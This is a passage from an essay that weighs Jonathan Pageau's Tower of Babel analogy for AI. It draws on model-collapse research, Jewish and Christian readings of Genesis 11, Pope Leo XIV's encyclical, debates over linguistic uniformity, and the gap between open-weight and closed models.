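They also proved a result for linear regression, a simpler kind of model, that helps explain the difference. If each round's data replace the last, the errors add up, and after *n* rounds the expected error is *n* times what it was after the first. If the data accumulate, the noise from round *k* has a weight of only 1/*k*. The total error grows as 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ..., which never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64 times the first round's error.

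The experiment is limited because the models were tiny and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the "original" stories. In a similar test with pictures of faces, error still rose slowly when the data accumulated, and details such as glasses largely disappeared from the generated faces.

*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) reaches a gloomier conclusion. It presents a proof that mixing in real data generally fails to remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. But its comparison holds the total amount of data fixed, so it shows that synthetic data are a poor replacement for the same amount of real data, not that models must get worse with every generation. Schaeffer and colleagues found eight definitions of model collapse in the research, so two papers can reach different conclusions about whether a model has collapsed from the same results.

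Pageau was right that AI text would pile up. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four web pages open to crawlers contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. Developers also deliberately train models on AI-generated text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) describes a collection of web pages rephrased by a model, totaling 486 billion tokens, or pieces of words, for use alongside the originals. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that rephrased text mixed with natural text did no harm in a single round of training, but textbook-style text written by a model often did.

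Yet by late 2026 the leading language models are far better at mathematics and programming than ChatGPT was when Pageau spoke. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, still regard collapse as inevitable for models trained on synthetic data alone, but they list keeping enough real data as one remedy. The prediction failed because developers did not have to rely only on synthetic data, which produces the worst results.

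The more credible danger now is the loss of rare things, which Schaeffer and colleagues expect to happen to some unknown extent. That would differ from Babel, because the models would become more alike instead of ceasing to understand one another. Pageau also meant the cannibalism as an image of what AI does to people, a "diminishing of the human spirit" as the machine's power grows. Better models are not evidence against that claim, and they could make the effect worse if people hand over more of their thinking.

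### The end of the story

Pageau is more pessimistic about the near future than about the final outcome. In 2024 he cited traditions around the Book of Enoch, an ancient Jewish work in which fallen angels teach people forbidden arts before the flood. He took them to mean that people had once joined technology to powers beyond themselves and ended an age by doing so. Vervaeke replied that the flood story also includes Noah, who stood in the right relationship to what is ultimate and responded with technology. Pageau agreed completely. The ark is also technology, and it carries people and animals through the disaster.

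He had ended the 2022 conversation in the same spirit, telling Peterson that he was sounding the alarm because he saw people rushing towards AI like lemmings off a cliff. His fears had grown during the COVID pandemic, he said, when the use of technology in Canada looked authoritarian to him. But he still expected a happy ending rather than a final collapse, and said that "in the end, truth wins". He didn't say how long the troubles before it would last or what would end them.

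## Where the comparison with Babel is disputed

Pageau's comparison assumes that the builders of Babel did something wrong and that the people building AI are doing it again. Other writers dispute both assumptions. Those below are discussing Genesis 11 or AI in general, not replying to Pageau, and some wrote years before he connected the two.

### What the builders did wrong

Jewish and Christian readers have explained the Babel story as one of pride and punishment since at least the Book of Jubilees. In 2007 Theodore Hiebert, an Old Testament professor at McCormick Theological Seminary, argued that it contains neither. According to The Christian Century's *Is the Tower of Babel wobbling?*, he takes the tower's "top in the heavens" as a common Near Eastern idiom for great height. The verb translated as "confuse" literally means to mix, as a cook mixes ingredients, and he thinks "disperse"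 is a more neutral translation than "scatter". He finds no disobedience or divine punishment in the story, though the stories before the flood clearly mention both. He concludes that it explains where the world's many cultures came from, and that God wanted them.

Ron Hendel, a scholar of the Hebrew Bible at Berkeley, agreed that the story is about the origin of cultures but thought it was also about hubris. God reverses what the builders do and hope for. God's words on seeing the city echo what he says in Eden before he expels Adam and Eve, and the builders' wish for a name contrasts with the story of Abraham, who gets a great name in a completely different way. *Linguistic incommensurability at the tower of Babel* (Hughes, 2025) cites other scholars who also answered Hiebert by defending the traditional reading. Hendel is right that God reverses the builders' plans, but that alone doesn't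 show they were wrong to want what they did.

If Hiebert is right about the Hebrew, the story is not a warning, and Pageau can't draw one about AI from it. He could appeal to the long tradition of reading the story as one about pride, but his warning would then be based on how readers have interpreted Genesis rather than on the text itself. Pageau could still use Hiebert's claim, quoted by Hughes, that "people desire uniformity and God desires diversity".

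Some readers think the builders' offence was staying put. God had told Noah's family to fill the earth, but their descendants settled on one plain. Rashbam, a twelfth-century French commentator, took roughly this view, which fits the builders' stated fear of being scattered. Nachmanides, writing in Spain a century later, thought this reading made the builders fools. The Bible-study site HaTanakh reports that he asked how one city could hold everyone, and whether the builders expected to have no children. In Christianity Today, the biblical scholar John Walton objects that families never like to part, as with Abram and his nephew Lot, and that this is different from refusing to fill the earth. He also reads God's words about filling the earth as permission rather than a command. Pageau can accept these objections because he wants people to gather, so he has to place the fault in how the builders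 did it.

Readers who treat the scattering as a blessing partly agree with Pageau. Working Preacher's *Commentary on Genesis 11:1-9* (2025) quotes the Old Testament scholar Walter Brueggemann, who thought God wanted a unity that "permits and encourages scattering". All people would look to God but live everywhere, in different families, languages and nations. This is much like Pageau's good town. But Pageau calls what follows the tower extreme chaos, while the commentary presents it as God putting the world back on course.

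Some ancient readers did not see the loss of a common language at Babel as a blessing. Church Life Journal's *The Mystery of Language and the Mystery of Pentecost* describes a group of Jewish scholars in Alexandria who asked why God would take away something so useful. They argued that people went on sinning without it, and that nothing did more for peace than learning another people's speech. The scholars' names are lost, but their objections survive because the philosopher Philo, who found them annoying, wrote a reply.

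Jonathan Sacks, the former British chief rabbi, offered a reading that answers their objection. In Genesis 10, the chapter before Babel, the nations already have their own languages. Sacks therefore argues, in OU Torah's *Individual and Collective Responsibility*, that the one language of Babel belonged to an empire that had forced it on the peoples it conquered. The Assyrian king Sargon II boasted of making peoples with "strange tongues" accept "a single voice". In Exodus, Pharaoh repeats the builders' phrasing, "Come, let us ... lest", when he plans to oppress the Israelites. On this reading, God gives the nations back the languages the empire had taken from them. In a passage reproduced by The Rabbi Sacks Legacy, Sacks cites the nineteenth-century rabbi Naftali Zvi Yehudah Berlin, who saw Babel as the first totalitarianism.

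Sacks pairs Babel with the flood. In his reading, individuals before the flood did as they liked, which led to violence, while at Babel the group crushed the individual, which led to oppression. Pageau describes nearly the same swings between chaos and order, so Sacks supports his view that unity can become tyrannical. They disagree about the ending. If a giant AI project broke up, Pageau's reading suggests that disorder would follow, while Sacks's suggests relief, at least for everyone who had been living under it.

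The weakness of Sacks's case is that Genesis 11 mentions no king or conquered people, and its builders talk to one another as equals. A king who claims that his subjects speak with one voice may also mean only that they obey him. In *Interfaith Respect is Vital* (The Times, 2011), Sacks himself grants that unity on earth sounds like a good thing. An essay in Jewish Journal goes further, suggesting that the builders may have spoken the "pure language" that the prophet Zephaniah hopes for, but weren't worthy of it.

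Pope Leo XIV applied the story of Babel to AI in his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, in May 2026. He contrasts Babel with the rebuilding of Jerusalem's walls, which Nehemiah led after the Babylonians had destroyed the city. Rosen (2026), in *What the Pope's Encyclical Misses About Language*, quotes Leo as saying that the city is reborn "through the shared responsibility of all", including priests, artisans and young people, with each family repairing its own section.

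This supports Pageau's idea that a good whole has room for its parts, but it is harder to reconcile with his claim, made to Vervaeke, that unity cannot be made. His good city, the heavenly Jerusalem, comes down from heaven, while people build Nehemiah's Jerusalem with their own tools. Leo's pair is therefore more useful to someone who has to judge an AI project before it is finished, because they can find out who shares in the work and the decisions. In the half-joking essay *Babel versus Nehemiah*, Stump, who writes for the science-and-faith organisation BioLogos, offers some tests of this kind: a system that makes a few people enormously rich and turns everyone else into training data is Babel, while one that helps disabled people get around more freely is a section of Nehemiah's wall.

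Chopra-McGowan, writing in the Jesuit magazine America (2026), objects that the two stories are not moral opposites. Babel is also about extraordinary cooperation, and Nehemiah's project also involved coercion and drawing boundaries. The last chapter of Nehemiah supports the point about coercion. When Nehemiah finds that half the children of mixed marriages can't speak the language of Judah, he curses their fathers, beats some of them and pulls out their hair. Shared work on the wall evidently did not prevent him from imposing a language. Chopra-McGowan suggests that Babel's most relevant warning may be against gathering human power into a single system, which is closer to Pageau's main worry than pride is.

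A Jewish legend about Babel supplies the human sacrifice that Pageau takes from the story of Moloch. Polonetsky and Tene (2026), in *The Pope Found Babel in AI. Here's What Rabbis Saw*, cite it from the *Pirkei de-Rabbi Eliezer*, a rabbinic retelling of the Bible. The tower had grown so tall that it took a year to carry a brick to the top, and the builders sat down and wept when a brick fell but kept working when a man did. Polonetsky and Tene compare this to companies that treat the people whose jobs they automate as items in a budget. The legend also fits the poorly paid workers Pageau described to Howland, though it is a later addition to Genesis, like Pageau's flood-proof tower.

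### Whether AI gives the world one language

The accounts of Pageau's 2026 talks do not mention the builders' single language, but Leo does. Rosen quotes him rejecting "the pretense that a single language — even a digital one" could translate everything about a person into data and performance.

Rosen, who has written about AI and ancient Jewish sources, calls language models "the anti-Babel". Following the writer Yuval Levin, he points out that people once needed a programming language to instruct a computer, but can now use their own everyday language. Language models used for instant translation and transcription look more like Pentecost than Babel, because they let people communicate without giving up their languages.

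This is a good answer to anyone who thinks AI will make everyone speak English, but it does less to answer Leo's complaint. A Welsh speaker could apply for a loan in Welsh and still get her answer from a system that represents her only as a row of numbers. Machine translation also differs from Pentecost in that a company stands between the speaker and the listener and could soften or omit what either says.

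The hope behind these tools is an old one. About a decade after the First World War, the campaigner Sylvia Pankhurst wrote that a common language would help unite the world's peoples and end the wars between classes and nations. Philip Seargant recalls her hope in warning that real-time speech translation could tear society apart. His fear makes more sense if a language is more than a set of labels. Church Life Journal describes another language as a new world to uncover, and Hughes, drawing on the philosopher Charles Taylor, connects understanding other people with changing how we understand ourselves. A translating earpiece lets someone talk to a neighbour without the small personal change that learning the neighbour's language requires.

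But most people would never have learned the language anyway. Stump counts helping someone talk to a neighbour across a language barrier as Nehemiah's kind of building. Much depends on whether people who use the earpiece would otherwise have learned the language or not talked at all. If people with good translation tools kept learning languages at the same rate, and got to know more of the neighbours they couldn't talk to before, that would count against Seargant's fear.

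AI could also make people write alike while they keep their separate languages. Rosen concedes that some versions of ChatGPT and Claude tend to use similar words and build sentences and paragraphs in similar ways, and that modern technology threatens some endangered languages. The stray goblins that Pageau discussed in May 2026 are a small example of how one company's models can spread a verbal habit to everyone who uses them. The loss of rare details in the model collapse studies also suggests that AI could make writing more uniform.

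All of this concerns what models write, and it doesn't show that the people who use them come to write alike, let alone think alike. To test that, researchers could ask people in several countries to describe a family festival, some with a model's help and some without, and then measure how similar the descriptions are. The content would matter more than the wording. An Indian and a Norwegian who describe their own festivals in the same tidy paragraphs have lost some style, but they have lost much more if both end up describing Thanksgiving. The comparison with a single language would fail if the texts written with a model's help were as varied as the others and smaller languages did not decline.

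AI might also cause the confusion of Babel without first supplying a common language. The programmer Armin Ronacher raises this possibility in an essay on software, *The Tower Keeps Rising* (2026). He notes that God leaves the builders their bricks and the knowledge of how to make them, and takes away only their ability to understand one another. A large software project also has a shared language, which consists of what everyone knows about what the parts mean, who looks after them, and why the system is designed as it is. Programmers used to maintain this knowledge partly because they had to read a colleague's code before they could change it. An AI agent can make the change without anyone learning much. Ronacher's title suggests that programmers keep building even after they lose this shared understanding, whereas the builders in Genesis stopped.

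Polonetsky and Tene have a similar worry about whole institutions. They quote a rabbinic story in which a builder at Babel asks for an axe, gets a shovel and attacks the man who handed it to him. They fear that AI could come to design and run markets and public services that work efficiently but that nobody understands. This worry fits Pageau's expectation of disorder better than the idea of a single world language does. It would be wrong if people working with AI agents understood their systems as well as before, which is quite possible, since an agent can also explain code to anyone who asks.

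### Whether a few companies control AI

Polonetsky and Tene write that two governments, about six companies and a handful of individuals hold most of the computing power, capital and talent behind advanced AI. They add that no earlier general-purpose technology was controlled by so few people. They give no figures for either claim, so both are informed impressions.

The main evidence on the other side is the spread of open-weight models. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable computers can run and alter a copy. In the past these models were far behind those with unpublished weights. SemiAnalysis calculated a combined score of 39.9 for Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, and 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo.

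Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open-weight models currently trail closed ones. For each open-weight model, he found when a publicly available closed model had first matched its score on an index that puts old and new models on one scale. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. It scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude model had reached Kimi's score 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier open-weight models had also been roughly two to six months behind when they were released, including Llama 3.1 at 71 days and DeepSeek-R1 at 130.

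Three months is best treated as the low end, because other measures give a longer delay. Epoch AI, a research group, puts the average since January 2026 at four months. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* gives a historical range of six to eighteen months, and calls it remarkable that laboratories with far smaller budgets have kept pace so steadily. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. The private tests are probably fairer, because developers can prepare a model for questions they have seen. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

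How much this delay matters depends on what someone wants the model for. A model a few months behind the best is good enough for comparing several versions of a news story, as Keller hoped people would. But a few months' lead might be all a government needs to find security flaws in a rival's software.

Size is a bigger obstacle for ordinary people. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, according to Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.5 terabytes, nearly a hundred times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. Most people who want to use the model will have to pay someone with a data centre to run it. They can at least choose among rival firms offering the same model, which they can't do when one company keeps the weights secret. But publishing a model doesn't make ownership of the computers more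 widespread, and only a few companies can afford to train such a model. Moonshot and Amazon can also decide not to publish their next models, though people would keep the copies they have already downloaded.

Attempts to restrain these companies could also centralize control. Polonetsky and Tene want law and democratic institutions to have the final say over AI, but they distrust a single global framework built largely on Western values. They would rather India, Europe and the United States made different rules. They cite a rule of ancient Israel's high court, under which a unanimous guilty verdict in a capital case acquitted the defendant, because unanimity suggested that the judges had stopped thinking. But a company can move its work to whichever country has the weakest rules, and a dangerous model can do harm far from where it was built. For a few of the worst dangers, a common rule may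 be worth the loss of variety.

Open-weight models are already evidence against the simplest form of the comparison, in which everyone ends up dependent on one tower. The evidence would be much stronger if these models stayed only a few months behind closed ones, many independent firms ran them, and large numbers of people used them instead. It would be weaker if they fell years behind or their developers stopped publishing them.

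None of these results would confirm or refute Pageau's own forecast, because he expects surveillance whether many people have AI or only a few. Evidence against it would be a long period in which anyone could download a capable model and governments did not respond by watching the whole population more closely.
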